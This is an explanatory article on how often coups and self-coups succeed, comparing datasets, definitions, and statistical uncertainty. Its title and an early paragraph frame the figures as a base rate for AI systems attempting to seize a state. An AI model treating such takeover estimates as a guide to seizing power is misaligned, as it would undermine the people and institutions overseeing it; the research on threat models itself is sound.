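# How often coups succeed or fail, and what this says about seizures of power by or with AI

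## What counts as a coup attempt, and when has one succeeded?

A coup d'état, or coup, is an illegal seizure of power in which soldiers or other members of the state apparatus remove the head of the government. The attackers' positions inside the state distinguish coups from revolutions, civil wars and invasions. *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reports more than 490 failed and successful coups since 1950. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011), which introduced a worldwide dataset of coups, found that about half of all attempts fail.

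"About half" is the success rate, which is the number of successful coups divided by the number of coup attempts. The attempt rate is the number of coup attempts per country per year. Attempts can become rarer while the success rate stays the same.

A success rate can serve as a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in a class of past cases (the reference class), used as a starting estimate for a new case. Suppose a commuter's train ran late on 20 of the last 100 working days. The base rate of lateness is 20%, a sensible first guess for tomorrow. But if snow falls overnight, the commuter might count only the snowy days. There were 10 of those, and the train ran late on 8, so the base rate becomes 80%. Both figures are correct, and choosing between them requires a judgment about which past days tomorrow most resembles. The snowy days seem the better match, but there are so few that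 one unusual day would move the figure by ten percentage points.

Writers on AI risk look to coups for a first guess at how often AI systems would fail if they tried to seize a state. If about half of human attempts fail, perhaps about half of attempts by AI systems would too.

Any count of coup attempts depends on someone's decision about which events to include. In 1970 the political scientist Claude Welch called a successful coup "a sharp, clear event, easy to date". Powell and Thyne thought this too optimistic. They merged the coup lists of 14 earlier studies, checked each of the 1,259 alleged coups, and rejected 809. Most of the rejected cases were rebellions, protests, rumors, or legal changes of government. For others, they found no evidence that anything had happened or could not tell which event the earlier author meant.

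They define a coup attempt as an effort to remove the chief executive that is both illegal and overt, and that comes from soldiers or "other elites" who belong to the state. Each part of this definition excludes a different kind of event.

### The target

An event counts as a coup attempt only if its perpetrators try to overthrow the chief executive. Earlier scholars mostly agreed on this, and it separates coups from milder ways of putting pressure on a government. Powell and Thyne give the example of a handful of Nepalese police who revolted against their officers over inferior food rations. This was a mutiny, because the police never directly challenged Prime Minister Koirala. Argentina in 1959 doesn't count either, because military pressure forced President Frondizi's entire cabinet to resign but Frondizi stayed in office. Less obviously, the rule also excludes the events of December 1964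 in South Vietnam, when military leaders dissolved the provisional legislature and arrested politicians but did not try to remove President Phan Khac Suu. Powell and Thyne dropped 46 alleged coups because they did not target the chief executive.

How the leader came to power makes no difference. The Council on Foreign Relations notes in its own, nearly identical definition that the targets can be elected leaders, autocrats or people who took power in an earlier coup. Which office the target must hold is a little less clear. Powell and Thyne (2011) write "sitting executive" in their article but "head of state" in the codebook to their dataset. The article's wording is safer, since in many countries the head of state is a monarch or a ceremonial president and somebody else governs.

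Whether a revolt by soldiers is a mutiny or a coup attempt depends on its target, as two events in Niger show. The coup scholar Salah Ben Hammou describes both in allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026). In 2025, soldiers at a garrison in Termit mutinied over poor living conditions and supply shortages, and detained the senior officers who flew in to negotiate. This was a serious breach of discipline, but the soldiers did not try to replace the country's ruler, General Abdourahamane Tchiani. In the coup attempt, on 29 August 2026, soldiers fought forces loyal to Tchiani for hours across the capital, Niamey.

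News agencies were slow to call the second event a coup attempt. The Associated Press report in ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (2026) used the word "mutiny" throughout, and Niger's defense ministry said soldiers had taken comrades hostage and fired at "sensitive" sites, without giving a cause. According to Radio France Internationale, in allAfrica's *Des dizaines d'arrestations parmi les soldats mutinés, retour au calme à Niamey* (2026), the soldiers tried to seize the presidential palace and national television before they dug in at the airport's military base. This is the best evidence of their aim, since soldiers with a grievance about supplies would have little reason to seize a television station. Powell and Thyne tentatively entered the event in their data as a coup attempt on the day it happened.

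### The perpetrators

Scholars disagreed much more about who can carry out a coup. Samuel Finer, whose work was a starting point for many later studies, counted only coups by the armed forces, and six of the other sources that Powell and Thyne reviewed were about as narrow. Morris Janowitz accepted any "organized factions", and some definitions included civilian groups and mercenaries. Powell and Thyne took a middle position, requiring the perpetrators to belong to the state but allowing civilian members of the government as well as soldiers and members of the security services.

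They had a statistical reason for including civilians. Civilian politicians often start a coup attempt alone, and the army later decides whether it succeeds. A dataset limited to attempts by soldiers omits many attempts that failed because soldiers refused to join, so it overstates the success rate. It would leave out the 1962 attempt led by Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, which collapsed because he could not win support throughout the military. The Council on Foreign Relations adds "with military backing" to its version of the definition, which, read strictly, might also exclude Dia.

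Soldiers of any rank can count as "elites," though the word suggests generals and ministers. Powell and Thyne recorded the 2026 fighting in Niamey in their dataset, even though the soldiers involved reportedly included junior officers and men from the front line.

A coup attempt must come from inside the state, which excludes rebellions and popular protests. When the FMLN, a coalition of left-wing guerrillas, launched its first major offensive in El Salvador in 1981, its leaders urged the army to defect. No part of the government helped them, so the offensive was an act of civil war rather than a coup attempt. Powell and Thyne rejected 153 alleged coups because they were insurgent fighting and another 43 because they were popular protests. The protests included the South Korean student demonstrations of 1960, which eventually led President Rhee to resign, but nobody within the government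 had tried to seize power.

A takeover by a foreign army is not a coup under this definition either, but a coup can have foreign help. Powell and Thyne count the overthrow of the Iranian prime minister Mosaddeq in 1953 as a coup because Iranians carried it out, although they write that it would probably not have happened without the CIA. They do not count the fall of the Ugandan dictator Idi Amin in 1979, because the Tanzanian army drove him out. *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2018* (Marshall and Marshall 2019), the codebook of a rival dataset, also lists Amin's fall as an ouster by foreign forces. The test is who played the main part. This is a matter of degree, so a case with more foreign involvement than Iran's could be hard to classify. The test applies only to the attacking side. Russian troops helped put down the soldiers in Niger in 2026, but that does not affect whether the soldiers had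 attempted a coup.

Only some assassinations count as coup attempts. Powell and Thyne include the killing of King Faisal II of Iraq in 1958 because the killers belonged to a conspiracy within the state. They leave out the death of the Rwandan president Juvénal Habyarimana in 1994, which they attribute to people outside the government. It is still disputed who shot down Habyarimana's plane, and one theory is that officers of his own army did it. Even if they did, counting his death as a coup attempt would require evidence of a larger conspiracy and of an attempt to take over the government.

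### The tactics

A coup attempt must be illegal. Finer was interested more broadly in any military intervention in civilian affairs, but soldiers, like other groups, can press a government without breaking the law. Powell and Thyne give an example from Thailand in 2008. During mass protests, General Anupong bluntly advised Prime Minister Somchai to step down. They don't count this as a coup attempt because they consider it legal political pressure.

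One could object that a general's advice always carries some threat, because he commands troops. Several older definitions count the threat of force as well as its use, and under those the Thai case depends on whether Somchai had reason to take the advice as a threat. Somchai refused to resign and the army did not remove him, which favors Powell and Thyne's reading. If he had resigned the next morning, the general's advice would have been harder to classify.

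The requirement that a coup be illegal also excludes changes of government that look abrupt but follow the constitution. Khaled el-Azm legally became premier of Syria in 1962 through a vote of confidence in the assembly, then quickly dissolved parliament and began to rule by decree. That later step was a self-coup, an illegal seizure of extra power by a leader already in office. It falls outside the definition because a leader cannot unseat himself.

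A coup attempt need not be violent. Powell and Thyne set no minimum number of deaths, and they observe that most attempts are bloodless. A minimum would have excluded most attempts and blurred the line between coups and civil wars, which researchers commonly identify by the number of deaths. Even without one, Powell and Thyne found 38 events in the Uppsala/PRIO data, a widely used dataset of armed conflicts, that they consider better described as coups. A researcher who uses both datasets to study how coups lead to civil wars could therefore count the same event as both cause and effect.

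Finally, the attempt must be overt. Powell and Thyne borrow two conditions from Finer. Someone must have made a visible move to claim power, and the event must be more than an allegation that surfaced afterwards in a trial. They do not count plots that the authorities uncovered, or the plotters abandoned, before any open move.

### The seven-day rule

Many attempts collapse within hours and are clearly failures. Others are harder to classify, such as the Soviet coup of August 1991, whose leaders deposed President Gorbachev for three days. To handle such cases, Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the perpetrators seize power and hold it for at least seven days.

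The one-week threshold comes from earlier work. William Thompson, in a 1973 study of the grievances of military coup-makers, counted a coup as successful if the new ruling arrangement lasted at least a week. Later scholars, including Robert Jackman and Patrick McGowan, did the same, so by 2011 results based on the one-week rule could be compared across studies.

Powell and Thyne call the threshold "somewhat arbitrary" and concede that a better rule exists in theory. Rosemary O'Kane proposed in 1987 that a coup succeeds if it installs a government of the conspirators' choosing. This is closer to the ordinary meaning of success, which is achieving what one set out to do. Powell and Thyne object that plotters do not always want to govern. In Mauritania in 2005, the military removed President Taya, and the coup leaders barred members of the military from standing in the elections that followed.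 The officers had brought down a government but had not picked the next one, so O'Kane's rule seems to count the coup as a failure.

To defend O'Kane's rule by saying that the Mauritanian officers chose an elected government and got it, a coder has to know what the officers wanted. Powell and Thyne think the approach fails on this requirement. Coup leaders almost always claim to act for democracy and freedom, whatever their motives. The seven-day rule requires only dates, which are far easier to check in a newspaper than motives.

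A "successful coup" in their data may therefore be short-lived, since a junta that falls on the eighth day counts as a success just as one that lasts for decades does. The rule also left open who exactly must hold power. Powell and Thyne have since adjusted this, and the current description of their data refers to the perpetrators "(or their agents)", which covers officers who put a civilian in charge and stay in the background.

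For a fixed list of attempts, a longer threshold can only lower the success rate or leave it unchanged, because it can turn successes into failures but not failures into successes. How far the rate falls depends on how many new rulers lose power soon after the first week. Marshall and Marshall require the new executive to exercise effective authority for at least one month, so they count a coup whose leaders hold power for ten days as a failure, although it would be a success under a one-week threshold.

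## How often do coups succeed in each dataset?

Powell and Thyne found 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. They have kept adding to the list since. Qi (2024), in *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, used a script to count the coups in their online file and found 245 successes in 491 attempts (49.9%) through 2023.

Newer attempts have hardly changed this figure. allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?* describes three from late 2025. Soldiers took power in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau, and an attempt in Benin collapsed within about a day. Adding these three gives 247 successes in 494 attempts, or 50%. Powell and Thyne first entered the August 2026 attempt in Niger without a final outcome. If they code it as a failure, the rate returns to 49.9%. There may have been other attempts since 2023, but each would change the rate by only about a tenth of a percentage point,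 because the list already has nearly 500. Revisions to old entries could matter more. In August 2026 Powell and Thyne announced that larger updates in the following weeks would change the data substantially.

The longest list comes from the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois. Version 2.2.2, from February 2026, contains 472 successful coups (labeled "realized") and 408 failed ones (labeled "attempted"), so 53.6% of the 880 attempts succeeded. This rate excludes the list's 281 conspiracies, which are plots rather than attempts. The Cline Center's definition is broader than Powell and Thyne's because it includes self-coups and coups by rebels.

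*Coup d'État Events, 1946-2015* (Marshall and Marshall, 2016) covers only countries whose population has passed 500,000. Pew Research Center's *Despite apparent coup in Zimbabwe, armed takeovers have become less common worldwide* counts 225 successful coups in this dataset, including the 2017 events in Zimbabwe.

*The Varieties of Coups D'état* (Chin, Carter and Wright, 2021) introduced the Colpus dataset, which separates coups that only replace the leader from those that change the ruling coalition. The same team's *Historical Dictionary of Modern Coups d'État* (2022) documents more than 582 attempts in 108 countries. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2023) identifies who led each of 474 successful and failed coups. A 2020 dataset built mainly to classify political regimes has 537 attempts and 243 successes, and its 45.3% success rate is the lowest in the table.

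| Dataset | Years | Coverage | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne, original article | 1950–2010 | Overt attempts by state elites; success means seven days in power | 457 | 227 | 49.7% |
| Powell and Thyne, Qi's count | 1950–2023 | Same | 491 | 245 | 49.9% |
| Cline Center, version 2.2.2 | 1945–early 2026 | Also rebels and self-coups | 880 | 472 | 53.6% |
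| Regime dataset of 2020 | 1950–2018 | Anyone linked to the state; attempts lasting up to a week | 537 | 243 | 45.3% |
| Marshall and Marshall, Pew Research Center's figure | 1946–2017 | Countries over 500,000 people; success means one month in power | – | 225 | – |
| *Historical Dictionary of Modern Coups d'État* | 1946 onward, 75 years | Coup attempts worldwide | 582+ | – | – |
| Eschenauer-Engler and Herre | 1950–2020 | Coups led by civilians or soldiers | 474 | – | – |

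Apart from the Cline Center's count, which uses a broader definition, the three most recent counts of successful coups are fairly close (225, 243 and 245), although they cover different periods. The counts of attempts range from 474 to more than 582, so most of the disagreement seems to be about failed coups.

Successful coups are easier to record than failed ones. When a coup succeeds, the country has a new ruler, and newspapers everywhere report it. A failed attempt may leave behind only a few arrests and a government statement. Marshall and Marshall are confident that their list of successes is comprehensive, but claim only "good coverage" of failed attempts. When the 2020 regime dataset was checked against rival lists, every success could be verified, but not every failure.

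The number of successes is thus more reliable than the number of attempts. If Powell and Thyne missed 50 failed attempts and no successes, the true success rate through 2023 would be 45.3% instead of 49.9%. If they missed about 120, it would be 40%. Their rate could also be too low, if they counted failed attempts that never happened.

### How Powell and Thyne built their list

The 14 earlier lists that Powell and Thyne merged had 2,141 entries for the years 1950 to 2006. Many of these lacked a month or a day. Powell and Thyne matched 882 entries to others with fuller dates, which left 1,259 alleged coups. For 377 of them, at least two lists agreed on the exact date and the outcome, so Powell and Thyne could quickly confirm them in historical records. They investigated the remaining 882 (the repeated number is a coincidence) in news archives and other sources, and confirmed only 73 and rejected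 809.

At this point they had 450 coup attempts. They then searched major media sources from 1950 to 2010 for attempts missing from the earlier lists and found seven more, for a total of 457. But their article names ten new events. Seven date from 2008 to 2010, after all the earlier lists had ended, and the other three are Seychelles in 1977, Russia in 1991 and Fiji in 2000.

The search turned up reassuringly few new events from the years that the earlier lists covered. But the Russian case is a little worrying. If it is the August 1991 attempt against Gorbachev, it was among the most closely watched coup attempts of the century, and a small failed revolt in a country with no foreign correspondents would have been much easier to overlook.

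The choice of sources also favored successes. According to Powell and Thyne's codebook, three of the 14 lists (those by Banks, Janowitz and O'Kane) contain no failed attempts. Failures could therefore enter the merged list through at most 11 of the 14. The later media search could have corrected this, but only for failures that the press reported.

### Testing for reporting bias

Powell and Thyne relied heavily on Western media and cite the *New York Times* for 77% of events. That figure overstates their dependence on the newspaper, because they prefer to cite it when they can, as other researchers can easily obtain it. Still, they worried about missing attempts in countries with few Western reporters and in the earliest years.

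They checked whether Western newspapers had neglected any region by looking at the 171 alleged coups for which they had found no evidence. Some of these may have been real events that an earlier scholar knew about from foreign-language sources or personal experience. A larger share of the alleged coups in a neglected region should therefore have been impossible to verify.

The share of unverifiable cases was highest in the regions that Western media are least likely to cover, but the differences were small. If the regions did not really differ, differences at least this large would appear by chance about 37% of the time (χ² = 4.27). Powell and Thyne found no clear trend over time either (r = –0.15, also not statistically significant). The 2000s had the fewest unverifiable cases, as one would expect, but the 1950s had the second fewest, even though news coverage should have been poorest then.

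These results are only mildly reassuring. An attempt that no earlier scholar recorded could not affect the test. More importantly, Powell and Thyne compared regions and periods, not failed and successful attempts. Newspapers could cover every region equally well and still miss failures more often than successes. The success rate would then be too high, and the test would not reveal it.

### What later searches added

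The growth of the Cline Center's list gives some idea of what a first search misses. The first version, released in 2013, combined Marshall and Marshall's list with four other sources. For version 2.0.0, the center added Powell and Thyne's data, required at least two sources for each event, and removed events that had fewer.

In January 2025 the center added 94 events to its dataset, including 66 from a review of events that Powell and Thyne had discarded. In February 2026 it added 67 more, including 47 that its researchers found by examining Colpus. The other 48 additions across both updates came from the center's routine annual reviews.

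Before these expansions, version 2.1.3 of the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* had 443 realized and 352 attempted coups, a success rate of 55.7%. Version 2.2.2 has 29 more successes and 56 more failures, which lowers the rate to 53.6%. About a third of the net additions succeeded, compared with more than half of the coups already on the list. Some of the change reflects new coups and corrections to old entries, so these figures don't isolate the effect of searching more thoroughly. But they fit the suspicion that early lists are more likely to omit failures than successes.

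The datasets have also borrowed from each other. Powell and Thyne used a 2007 version of Marshall and Marshall's list. In 2011, Marshall and Marshall compared their list with Powell and Thyne's and added some cases. The Cline Center drew on both. If all of them overlooked the same failed coup, comparing the datasets would not reveal it. So the agreement among several lists on a success rate near one half is weaker evidence than it would be if each team had compiled its list independently.

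### How precise is the rate?

Even a perfect list of coup attempts would leave some uncertainty about how likely coups are to succeed, because luck plays a part and some of the 491 attempts in Powell and Thyne's list could easily have gone the other way. This differs from the uncertainty in an opinion poll, since Powell and Thyne try to include every attempt rather than a sample. To estimate it, one can treat each attempt as the toss of a coin with an unknown bias and ask which biases would plausibly produce 245 successes in 491 tosses.

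The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error. For a success rate *p* in *n* attempts, it is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.499 × 0.501/491) ≈ 0.0226,

or about 2.3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the observed rate, so it runs from about 45.5% to 54.3%. The rates in the different datasets, from 45.3% to 53.6%, happen to span a similar range.

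The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't help predict the result of another. This is doubtful because attempts in the same country often involve the same army and the same rivalries, and sometimes they are barely separate events. In the 2020 regime dataset, 34 country-years have more than one attempt, even though its compilers merged attempts that occurred within days of each other. If related attempts tend to end the same way, the 491 attempts provide less information than 491 independent ones would, and the true interval is wider.

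### Regions and countries

In Powell and Thyne's original data, success rates differ by region. Asia has the highest rate, at 55.9% of 59 attempts, followed by Africa (51.5% of 169), the Americas (48.3% of 145) and the Middle East (45.8% of 72). Europe has the lowest, at 33.3%, but that is based on only 4 successes in 12 attempts. One more success would have raised it to 41.7%, and the 95% interval runs from about 14% to 61%.

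If all five regions had the same underlying success rate, chance alone would produce regional differences at least as large as these more than half the time. So the regional figures give little reason to use a different base rate for, say, Asia than for the Middle East.

Later figures for Africa are also close to the world rate. Noon Post reports 492 attempts worldwide, including 220 in Africa, of which 109 (49.5%) succeeded. This can't be compared directly with the earlier African figure, because some attempts must have been reclassified as African. Africa's total is 51 higher than in the original article, while the world total is only 35 higher. Perhaps the original article counted some North African countries as part of the Middle East.

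Countries differ more. Qi's script, which reads Powell and Thyne's own file, gives these figures for 11 of the countries with the most attempts:

| Country | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiti | 13 | 9 | 69.2% |
| Syria | 12 | 8 | 66.7% |
| Thailand | 12 | 8 | 66.7% |
| Guatemala | 10 | 5 | 50.0% |
| Bolivia | 23 | 11 | 47.8% |
| Burundi | 11 | 5 | 45.5% |
| Ecuador | 11 | 5 | 45.5% |
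| Sudan | 17 | 6 | 35.3% |
| Argentina | 20 | 7 | 35.0% |
| Iraq | 12 | 4 | 33.3% |
| Venezuela | 13 | 0 | 0.0% |

Haiti's 9 successes in 13 coup attempts could be due to chance. If every attempt were equally likely to succeed or fail, a country with 13 attempts would have about a 13% chance of at least 9 successes. With this many countries to compare, at least one would probably do that well.

Venezuela's record is harder to dismiss as chance. If each attempt there had an independent one-half chance of success, the probability of 13 failures in a row would be (1/2)¹³, or 1 in 8,192. This somewhat overstates how surprising the record is, because Venezuela was picked out after looking through the whole list. Under the same assumption, at least one of the 15 countries with the most attempts would have no successes about 0.7% of the time, which is still rare.

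Part of the explanation may be how researchers classify events. In January 1958 the dictator Marcos Pérez Jiménez fled Venezuela after violent demonstrations supported by dissident soldiers. Marshall and Marshall treat this as a forced resignation rather than a coup, but a researcher who gave the soldiers more credit could have recorded a success. In April 2002, military officers removed President Hugo Chávez, but he returned to office within days, so the attempt counts as a failure under the seven-day rule. Counting either case as a success would still leave Venezuela's record unusual, because even one success in 14 attempts would be far fewer than expected if each attempt had a 50% chance of succeeding.

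The variance in success rates across the 11 countries in the table is about twice what it would be if every attempt were independent and had the same chance of success. Chance would produce this much variation only about 2% of the time. Without Venezuela, the countries look entirely consistent with a single shared rate, but 10 to 23 attempts per country are too few to reveal moderate differences.

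If the doubled variance applied to the whole dataset, the 95% interval for the world rate would widen to roughly 44% to 56%. That interval is probably too wide, because most countries have had far fewer attempts than these 11, so fewer of their attempts could be related to each other.

An estimate of the chance that a new attempt in Venezuela would succeed depends far more on the choice of reference class than on this interval. The success rate is about 50% worldwide and 0% in Venezuela, but 13 failures do not show that success is impossible. Even if each attempt had a 20% chance of success, 13 independent attempts would all fail about one time in 18. Venezuela's record is a good reason to guess well below one half, but it is too short to show how far below.

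## How does the rate change with what is counted?

The claim that half of all coups fail counts only open attempts, and many conspiracies never get that far. The Cline Center lists 281 conspiracies in addition to 880 open attempts. Counting all 1,161 events lowers the success rate from 53.6% to 40.7%.

Which figure to use depends on what one wants to predict. For someone who sees tanks outside the presidential palace, the rate for open attempts is the right starting point. Someone who hears that a few colonels have begun to meet in secret needs a different number, the chance that a plot ends in power. This is the product of two other chances:

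P(plot succeeds) = P(plotters make an open move) × P(open move succeeds).

If every open attempt began as a plot, the Cline Center's figures put the first factor at 880/1,161, or 75.8%, and the second at 53.6%. The first looks much too high, because it would mean that about three in four plots become open attempts. Plotters can drop their plan at any time, for example because an ally backs out or the army transfers them to another town, and most abandoned plots are probably missing from the list.

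### Missing plots and invented plots

Plotters who give up have good reason to keep quiet, so an abandoned plot usually leaves no record. The Cline Center lists 281 conspiracies. If the true number were three times that, the success rate would fall to 27.4%, and if it were ten times that number, the rate would fall to 12.8%.

Some recorded plots never existed. Harvey Kebschull, who studied failed coups, warned in 1994 that a plot could be "deliberately contrived nonsense" that helps a regime impose emergency rule or suppress a particular group. Powell and Thyne cite this as one reason for leaving plots out of their data. Marshall and Marshall include plots but separate those the authorities thwarted from those officials merely alleged. They note that governments often use such allegations to justify repressing opposition leaders. They also consider their own coverage of both categories questionable.

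If governments had invented half of the Cline Center's 281 conspiracies, and no real ones were missing, the success rate would be about 46%. If all of them were fake, it would rise only to 53.6%, the rate for open attempts. Missing plots could lower the rate by much more than fake ones could raise it. The true share of plots that succeed is therefore probably below 40.7%, the rate with all 281 counted, but nobody knows by how much.

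It can be hard to tell a real conspiracy from an invented one, as with an alleged plot in Nigeria. In late September 2025 the authorities arrested a group of serving and retired officers. The military first called the arrests a "routine internal process" to maintain discipline, and only later acknowledged that it was investigating a coup plot. Many Nigerians thought the plot was a ruse, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by the newspaper Premium Times.

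The newspaper had obtained about 7,400 pages of investigation records, including suspects' statements, bank records and chat messages. Investigators identified Colonel Mohammed Ma'aji as the main coordinator. He had twice failed to win promotion to brigadier general, and one participant had dismissed him as a "joker" for failing to deliver the logistics. The army allegedly lured him to his arrest with a meeting about his promotion.

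In October 2025, a researcher could reasonably have classified this as routine discipline, a fabrication or a real conspiracy. The records make a real conspiracy much more likely. However, they come from the investigators, and suspects' statements in custody are weaker evidence than bank transfers. The military's first explanation shows that governments sometimes play down plots. None of this affects Powell and Thyne's success rate, because the officers never made an open move.

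### What Powell and Thyne discarded

The 809 alleged coups that Powell and Thyne rejected give another view of how much the definition matters. They sorted them by reason:

| Reason for rejection | Alleged coups |
|---|---|
| No evidence that anything happened | 171 |
| No open move to seize power | 167 |
| Rebel or insurgent fighting | 153 |
| Unclear which event the earlier author meant | 89 |
| Seizure of extra power by the sitting leader | 52 |
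| Target was not the chief executive | 46 |
| Legal attempt to remove the leader | 45 |
| Popular protest | 43 |
| Assassination attempt without a wider conspiracy in the state | 25 |
| Action by foreign governments or mercenaries | 18 |

(The article's text gives 139 unclear cases, but its percentages imply 89, and only 89 makes the categories add up to 809.)

The 167 cases without an open move are mostly plots and rumors. In October 2000, for example, the Haitian government arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged plot, and it is unclear whether they would have acted. None of these cases could have been a success, so adding them all to Powell and Thyne's original 457 attempts would lower the success rate from 49.7% to 36.4%.

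Of the 171 cases without evidence, a few seem to be data-entry errors, such as a wrong country or year, but others may have been real. If a third of the 171 were real failed attempts and the rest never happened, the success rate would be about 44%.

Counting rebel attacks as coups raises a different problem, because a rebel army usually has to defeat the government's forces, while coup plotters need enough of those forces to join them or stand aside. Rebel fighting accounts for 42.9% of the entries that Powell and Thyne rejected from one list of coups in the Americas, but for none of those they rejected from Janowitz's list.

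Powell and Thyne stress that most of the events they rejected were what the original researchers meant to count, and some have since entered the Cline Center's broader list.

### Events that researchers reclassified

Researchers sometimes reclassify events within a dataset. In February 2024, the Cline Center moved a December 2022 event in Brazil from attempted coup to conspiracy. Moving one failed attempt hardly affects the success rate, but the effect could be larger if many cases are close to the boundary between conspiracies and failed attempts. Counting 50 of the 408 failed attempts as conspiracies would raise the success rate for open attempts from 53.6% to 56.9%, while counting 50 conspiracies as failed attempts would lower it to 50.8%.

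Other changes correct plain mistakes. On 10 February 2026 the Cline Center released a version of its coup dataset that wrongly labeled one event a conspiracy. Judging by its identification number, the event was the one in Guinea-Bissau on 26 November 2025, when soldiers took power. The center released a corrected version a week later and withdrew the faulty files.

Researchers can also disagree about who tried to seize power. Powell and Thyne record a failed coup by Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, in 1962. Marshall and Marshall list the same power struggle, in December 1962, as a takeover by the sitting president, Léopold Senghor, so it counts as a failure in one dataset and a success in the other.

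Powell and Thyne count the Honduran army's ouster of President Manuel Zelaya in 2009 as a coup, but Marshall and Marshall classify it as a forced resignation, noting that Congress then followed constitutional procedure in appointing a replacement.

### How often do self-coups succeed?

Powell and Thyne leave out self-coups. Researchers who do count them usually find a much higher success rate than for ordinary coups.

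John Chin and Joe Wright, two of the three researchers behind the Colpus dataset, reported in *Asia Times* that more than four in five of 46 self-coup attempts by democratically elected leaders since 1945 succeeded. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a 2024 doctoral thesis by Zhu Qi, gives a similar rate of 79%, or 87 successes in 110 attempts. Zhu's script also produced the count of Powell and Thyne's coups through 2023.

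The two figures agree less than they seem to because they count different events. Chin and Wright require an illegal act, so they leave out Bolivia in 2017, for example, where the courts approved an extension of President Evo Morales's term limits. Zhu counts leaders who stay beyond their original term, including by means that look legal. The most common method in Zhu's data, with 46 cases, is changing the rules to allow re-election. Zhu leaves out leaders who seize extra power without trying to stay longer, but Chin and Wright include them.

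In *The Trump Self-Coup Attempt* (2022), Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze started from the Cline Center's data and identified 31 self-coups. The attempts succeeded in 18 of 21 cases in dictatorships, 2 of 7 in presidential democracies, and 2 of 2 in parliamentary democracies.

| Source | What it covers | Self-coups | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chin and Wright in Asia Times | Illegal power grabs by elected leaders | 46 | Over 80% |
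| Zhu | Leaders who extend their time in office, often by legal-looking means | 110 | 79% |
| Pion-Berlin and colleagues | Attacks on another branch of government, in dictatorships | 21 | 86% |
| Pion-Berlin and colleagues | The same, in democracies | 9 | 44% |

The figures for democracies conflict. If each attempt had an independent 80% chance of success, the probability of 4 or fewer successes in 9 attempts would be only about 2%. Different definitions are a likelier explanation than chance. Pion-Berlin and colleagues count cases in which a leader coercively obstructs or shuts down another branch of government. Chin and Wright's list is five times as long and includes many cases of election interference and attacks on opposition parties, which may be easier to carry out.

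The teams also seem to disagree about what counts as failure. In 2020, President Nayib Bukele of El Salvador entered the legislature with armed soldiers and police to demand approval of a loan, but backed down after the Supreme Court ruled against him. Pion-Berlin and colleagues count this as a failed self-coup. Bukele remained president for years, yet Chin and Wright report that only one leader in their data, Joaquín Balaguer of the Dominican Republic, stayed in office for more than a year after a failed self-coup. They must have left the Salvadoran case out or counted it as a success.

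Marshall and Marshall list 35 takeovers by sitting rulers, but their list cannot provide a success rate because it includes a case only if the ruler imposed an autocratic regime. The longest list, in Goldsmith's *Power Grabs from the Top* (2024), draws on eight earlier datasets and original research. It has 147 self-coups from 1950 to 2022, plus 90 candidates that did not fully meet the criteria. Goldsmith notes that researchers disagree even about where and when self-coups have happened.

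Including self-coups raises the overall success rate only modestly, because ordinary coups are much more common. Adding Zhu's 110 cases to Powell and Thyne's 491 attempts through 2023 would raise the success rate from 49.9% to 55.2%. Adding Chin and Wright's 46 cases instead would raise it to about 52.5%.

Self-coups probably explain only a little of why the Cline Center's rate is higher than Powell and Thyne's. Pion-Berlin and colleagues give outcomes for 30 self-coups outside monarchies, of which 22 succeeded. Removing these from the Cline Center's current totals would lower its rate by less than a percentage point, to 52.9%.

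### Why incumbents have an advantage

Someone who already holds office does not need to capture it. A president gives orders through the normal chain of command, and officials are used to obeying them, so an officer who wants to stop the president has to disobey the government. A colonel who seizes the presidential palace still has to convince the rest of the army and the civil service that he is in charge, and any officer who helps him has to break with the existing government.

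Presidents also have legal powers that other plotters lack, such as emergency powers, as Won (2025) points out in *Testing Democratic Resilience*. Zhu adds that incumbents can proceed gradually, building support as they go, and can make a power grab look lawful. In Zhu's data, all 14 leaders who removed term limits succeeded, as did all 9 who delayed elections and all 9 who had themselves declared leader for life. Of the 4 who openly rejected an election result, only 1 succeeded.

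Those perfect records are somewhat doubtful. A leader who delays an election has thereby stayed in power longer than the law allowed. A president who privately considers a delay and drops the idea may never appear in the data. Like the data on plots, the data on gradual self-coups could therefore be missing many abandoned attempts, and the true success rate may be lower than 79%.

The need for help also limits the incumbent's advantage. Pion-Berlin and colleagues argue that a president who breaks the constitution needs co-conspirators, above all in the armed forces, because legislators and judges will not comply voluntarily. They examined nine self-coups in at least minimally democratic countries. The three presidents who shut down their legislatures, in Pakistan, Peru and Uruguay, all had military support, but among those who failed, only Bukele had it.

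Officers may also abandon a president who is already losing, so this pattern does not prove that the army decides the outcome. In Ecuador in 2005, Congress voted to depose President Lucio Gutiérrez after he tried to remove the Supreme Court's judges. The military withdrew its support only when he refused to leave.

### South Korea's failed self-coup

At 22:27 on 3 December 2024, South Korean president Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. His opponents controlled the National Assembly and were blocking his agenda. The decree banned all political activity, including the Assembly's, and put the media under military control, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *2024 Martial Law Crisis in South Korea and Democratic Resilience*.

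Soldiers tried to enter the Assembly building, but 190 of its 300 members, including 18 from Yoon's party, gathered there and voted unanimously to end martial law. Martial law ended within hours.

Yoon had the main advantages of an incumbent, including emergency powers and, at first, open military support. Parliament's vote alone might not have stopped him. Under South Korean law, parliament can demand that the president cancel martial law but cannot veto the declaration, according to *Lessons from South Korea's martial law crisis* (2025), by the American public broadcaster OPB. The soldiers' reluctance to use force also mattered. The political scientist Kang Won-taek attributes this partly to the events of May 1980, when the military killed pro-democracy protesters in Gwangju.

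Yoon had also prepared poorly. Chin and Wright consider it very unusual that he apparently acted without first securing his party leaders' support. GIGA, a German research institute, reports a scholarly consensus that self-coups need at least the tacit support of the security forces. Yoon lacked reliable support from either group, so his failure is not strong evidence against a high success rate for incumbents who prepare better.

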